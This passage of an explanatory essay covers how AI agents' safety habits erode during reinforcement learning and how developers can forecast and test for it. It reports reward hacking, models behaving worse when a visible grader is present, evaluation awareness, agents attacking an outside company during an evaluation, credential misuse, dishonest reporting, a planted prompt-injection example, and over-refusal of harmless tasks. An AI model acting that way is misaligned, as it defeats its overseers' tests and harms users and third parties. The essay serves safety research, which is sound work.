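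A hundred clean rollouts are therefore weak evidence that the habit will survive, since it could still be close to reversing by the end of the run. With 2,500 clean rollouts, a direct reversal is very unlikely in the two-action model, although the agent might still receive 2,400 malware requests and fulfil about 120 of them. A real model may generalise from far fewer examples than the two-action model needs. In Baines and colleagues' crew-assignment experiment, changing 164 supervised examples was enough to overturn the seeded rule.

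Sampling can't bring the upper bound on expected visits close to zero. To push it below one visit in the run's two million rollouts, the developer would need to sample six million rollouts without a trigger, three times as many as the run contains. She will usually learn more by searching the tasks directly, for example by scanning every repository for access tokens and every prompt for requests the agent should refuse.

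### How a habit changes class during a run

All these estimates describe the model as it was when the developer sampled it. As an agent becomes more capable, it gets further into its tasks and encounters situations that the warm-started model never reached. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model trained for long-running tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. These failures occurred during use, not training, but an agent that works for longer during training would meet new triggers for the same reason.

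The reward difference changes when the agent learns to earn reward from the alternative. At the start of the invented run, the agent may fail to use many of the keys it tries. Suppose it later searches file systems more widely and finds stray keys in 5% of rollouts. If it has also learned to make nearly all of them work, so that D is −0.9, the predicted time for the credentials habit to fall to 50% drops from 93,000 updates to about 2,100, which is roughly the length of the whole run. A habit that was untouched at first can become suppressed in the same way, once the agent starts to encounter its trigger.

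Developers also change the environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for training frontier models without live internet access, a policy OpenAI adopted after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. This is a sensible way to contain a model, but restraint towards live outside services probably also comes up less often in training as a result, so a developer who follows the policy should expect that habit to move towards the untouched class.

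Keeping the first two estimates up to date takes little extra compute, because the run already produces the rollouts and a program can count the triggers in them. Updating the reward difference requires sampling new continuations from the current model.

### Testing each checkpoint

Rollouts show whether the agent still behaves safely only in situations that come up in training. To check an untouched habit, the developer has to trigger it herself. She can keep a set of trigger prompts out of training and run them on every *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through the run.

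The prompts should include agent tasks as well as chat. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models that refused unsafe chat requests often complied when the same task involved tools. OpenAI similarly concluded from its long-running model that a useful evaluation should match real use in both the kind and length of its trajectories. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in production.

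How a test presents the task can also affect the result. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it in a prompt that its work would be graded, and put a visible grader in the environment, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do. A developer who tests only ordinary requests would miss this change, so some of the trigger prompts should look like training tasks, with a visible score to earn.

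Counting safe responses is a poor way to track a habit that starts near 100%. In the two-action model, a habit that started at 99% would still give about 196 safe responses to 200 prompts when it was halfway to its reversal, and the drop from 198 would be too small to notice. For refusals, the developer can track the total probability of openings that begin a refusal from one checkpoint to the next. For a longer behaviour, such as stopping to ask, she can save the situation just before the decision and sample many continuations from it.

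### What averages hide

An overall safety score can stay level while one habit disappears, so the developer should report each habit separately. For example, a hypothetical test set might have 700 harmful chat requests and 100 prompts for each of the coding agent's other three habits. If refusals rise from 95% to 98%, while asking before deletion falls from 90% to 75% and honest reporting from 85% to 70%, the overall score falls only from 94% to 93%.

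The same problem occurs within a single habit. In research on knowledge, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training:

- forgetting = share of questions that go from right to wrong
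- backward transfer = share of questions that go from wrong to right

A task average shows only the net change in correct answers, so it stays the same if 15% of answers go from right to wrong and another 15% go from wrong to right.

Some flips are luck. Two models that guess at random on yes/no questions will produce 25% forgetting, because the first is right half the time and the second is then wrong half the time. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such flips as

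(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract it. They applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after various kinds of further training, on about 100 sets of questions. When developers trained base models to reason, by supervised training or reinforcement learning, the models usually improved a lot at mathematics and logic. Forgetting was low in most areas but moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture. An average over all the areas would have concealed those losses.

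The study measured knowledge, so it can't show how much safe behaviour erodes. A flip doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. One mathematics model, for example, did badly in many areas largely because it stopped following the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

The method also works for safety tests if the developer allows for chance there as well. Suppose a model behaves safely with probability 95% on every one of 1,000 trigger prompts, and training changes nothing. If she samples one response per prompt at each of two checkpoints, about 48 prompts will go from safe to unsafe and about 48 from unsafe to safe. Sampling each prompt ten times makes real changes much easier to see. A prompt that goes from ten safe responses to two has almost certainly changed, and if several such prompts concern production databases, the developer has found a narrower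 behaviour that she should track separately.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes the held-out prompts less informative because the model may behave differently when it recognises them. With invented numbers, suppose a model behaves safely on 99% of the tests it recognises and on 80% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 40% of the tests, it scores 88%. If training then raises recognition to 80% and lowers safe behaviour on unrecognised tests to 60%, the score rises to 91%, although the model has become much less safe in situations it takes to be real.

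The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as in Anthropic's experiment, where the model behaved worse when it expected a grade. So the developer can't correct for evaluation awareness with a fixed discount and has to measure it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would stop a run.

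The model's written reasoning is one source of evidence, since the model sometimes writes there that a task looks like a test. The developer can report results separately for responses with and without such a remark. This works only if training hasn't taught the model to omit these remarks, which is a good reason to follow another of OpenAI's recommendations and hide the reasoning from automated graders. Even then, a model can recognise a test without writing it down, so prompts built from real work are safer evidence than obviously artificial ones.

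### What a short pilot run can show

A pilot run trains the model for a short time with the real tasks and grader. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour and gather more evidence of alignment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

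A stable rate in a pilot is no reason to expect that a habit will survive the full run. In the invented example, a pilot of 100 updates covers 5% of the run. The formula predicts that honest reporting would fall from 85% to about 79% in the pilot, which a test with 1,000 prompts would detect. Asking before deletion would fall only from 90% to 89%, which is within the noise, but the full run would reverse that habit after about 1,100 updates.

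The pilot is more useful for measuring whether visit rates and reward differences have changed. The developer could also run a second pilot on a copy of the model with a weaker habit, which would show the direction and strength of the pressure long before the firmly seeded model does. If that copy asks before deleting only half the time, the same 100 updates would lower the rate to about 43%. The weakened copy would be unsuitable for release.

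Little public evidence exists on how accurate such forecasts would be. Plaut comes closest to testing one. He reports that he had expected training for helpfulness to reduce safety sharply, but it reduced safety only modestly. This shows that an informed researcher can misjudge the size of an effect, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of this procedure, because Plaut's forecast was a single qualitative hypothesis about preference training on fixed data.

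A proper test would record a probability for each habit before the run and score it afterwards. It could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the forecast came true, 0 if not). A forecast with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The procedure should also beat a forecast that every habit will stay at its warm-start rate, because otherwise the visit rate and reward difference haven't improved the prediction.

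### Which remedy suits which habit?

| Class | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Replay stored examples, or add environments that contain the trigger | The new environments may reward the unsafe action |
| Suppressed | Change the reward or the environment so that the safe action no longer loses | The agent may become needlessly cautious |
| Neutral | Keep measuring, or add a small reward | A new shortcut may give the habit a cost |
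| Reinforced | Keep the reward | The agent may overuse the habit |

In August 2026, OpenAI announced measures of both main kinds for its most capable models. It was improving reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more tasks, and widening training to cover more behaviours that could cause harm in external systems.

Adding triggers without fixing the reward can turn an untouched habit into a suppressed one. Suppose a developer worried about losing malware refusals makes 10% of the training tasks malware requests, but keeps the old grader that only runs tests. Refusing gets a reward of 0, while complying gets 0.7 on average. The refusal rate, which training did not directly affect before, would fall from 95% to 50% in about 700 updates. Shi and colleagues made 10% of their maths problems unanswerable, but avoided this mistake by also rewarding "I don't know" on those problems.

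In replay, the developer trains on stored refusals or holds the model close to its earlier behaviour on stored prompts, so the task grader never scores the responses. Replay protected old skills in games, but it also preserves faults such as needless refusals. An environment with a corrected reward is better when the developer wants the agent to improve its judgement.

Designers can sometimes make caution more rewarding without adding an explicit bonus for it. In the example, asking before deletion lost reward because nobody answered. A simulated user who replies would remove most of that loss. If the user also sometimes says "no", and the grader checks whether the right files are still there, asking could earn more reward than deleting without asking.

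The developer can't list every trigger in advance, so she depends on spill-over for the ones she misses. The best evidence that spill-over can help comes from an OpenAI experiment that mixed a small share of scenarios rewarding good conduct into ordinary reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that adversarial prompts that badly destabilised the baseline model had far less effect on the model with this training.

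### Rewarding safe tool use and refusal directly

Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research combine both main remedies in a method called MOSAIC. They train agents on about 2,000 tasks, of which some are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be finished either safely or unsafely. The agent plans, may write an explicit safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. Refusing is an action like any other tool call, so GRPO can make it more or less likely.

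The reward comes from a language model that compares complete attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each prompt gets four attempts, and an attempt earns one point for each other attempt it beats and half a point for each tie. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to enter a password elsewhere. One attempt refuses at once, one starts to follow the instruction but stops late, and two enter the password. The first earns 3 points, the second 2 and the others half a point each. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a judge that scores each attempt separately often misses the difference between refusing early and stopping late, because both avoid the harmful result.

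Two further terms reward correct formatting and penalize turns longer than 400 tokens. A short safety check therefore loses no reward, so the developer has removed one of the usual disincentives to caution.

The table shows before-and-after results on tasks from other benchmarks. An injection attack is an instruction that an attacker plants in the agent's input.

| Model | Harm score on malicious tasks | Refused malicious tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Direct injection attacks that succeeded |
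|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |

Qwen2.5-7B became clearly safer with few extra refusals of harmless tasks. Phi-4 began as the most cautious model, refusing 43% of harmless tasks. Training removed many of those refusals, but the model also refused fewer malicious tasks and more attacks on it succeeded, a decline that averaging the three models would have hidden. A plausible explanation is that training weakened a general tendency to refuse, so refusals fell on harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.

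Some of the improvement may come from the plan-and-check structure rather than from reinforcement learning. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same structure without training it, its refusals of malicious tasks rose from 0% to 92%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 19%. The training experiment also rewarded safety throughout, so it shows how to strengthen a safe behaviour but not how long the behaviour would last in a later run that rewarded only task completion.

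### What OpenAI proposes to document before a run

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

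Several guidelines in OpenAI's proposal would supply the estimates in the forecast. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends using both AI agents and people to review training datasets, which would help to find triggers. It also recommends adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their environments, which changes the reward difference for honest work. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes further headings from the proposal, including analysis of earlier runs, backtesting and worst-case stress tests. Earlier runs would be well suited to testing the forecasting procedure, since the developer already knows how they ended.

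thezvi also wants an attempt to count as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it. The same rule makes sense for checkpoint tests. An agent that tries to use someone else's key and hits a permission error has taken the unsafe action, and a test that records only successful misuse would overestimate how often the agent behaves safely.

By November 2026, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases, requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and making each model pass a safety review before it moved from research to internal use and from there to release.

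OpenAI also began to let outsiders examine the training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes a four-month project by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. One claim Apollo will assess is that training did not incentivise subversion (covert work against the developers' intentions). OpenAI agreed to provide selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. An assessor could in principle use these to measure visit rates and reward differences independently. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind its conclusions.
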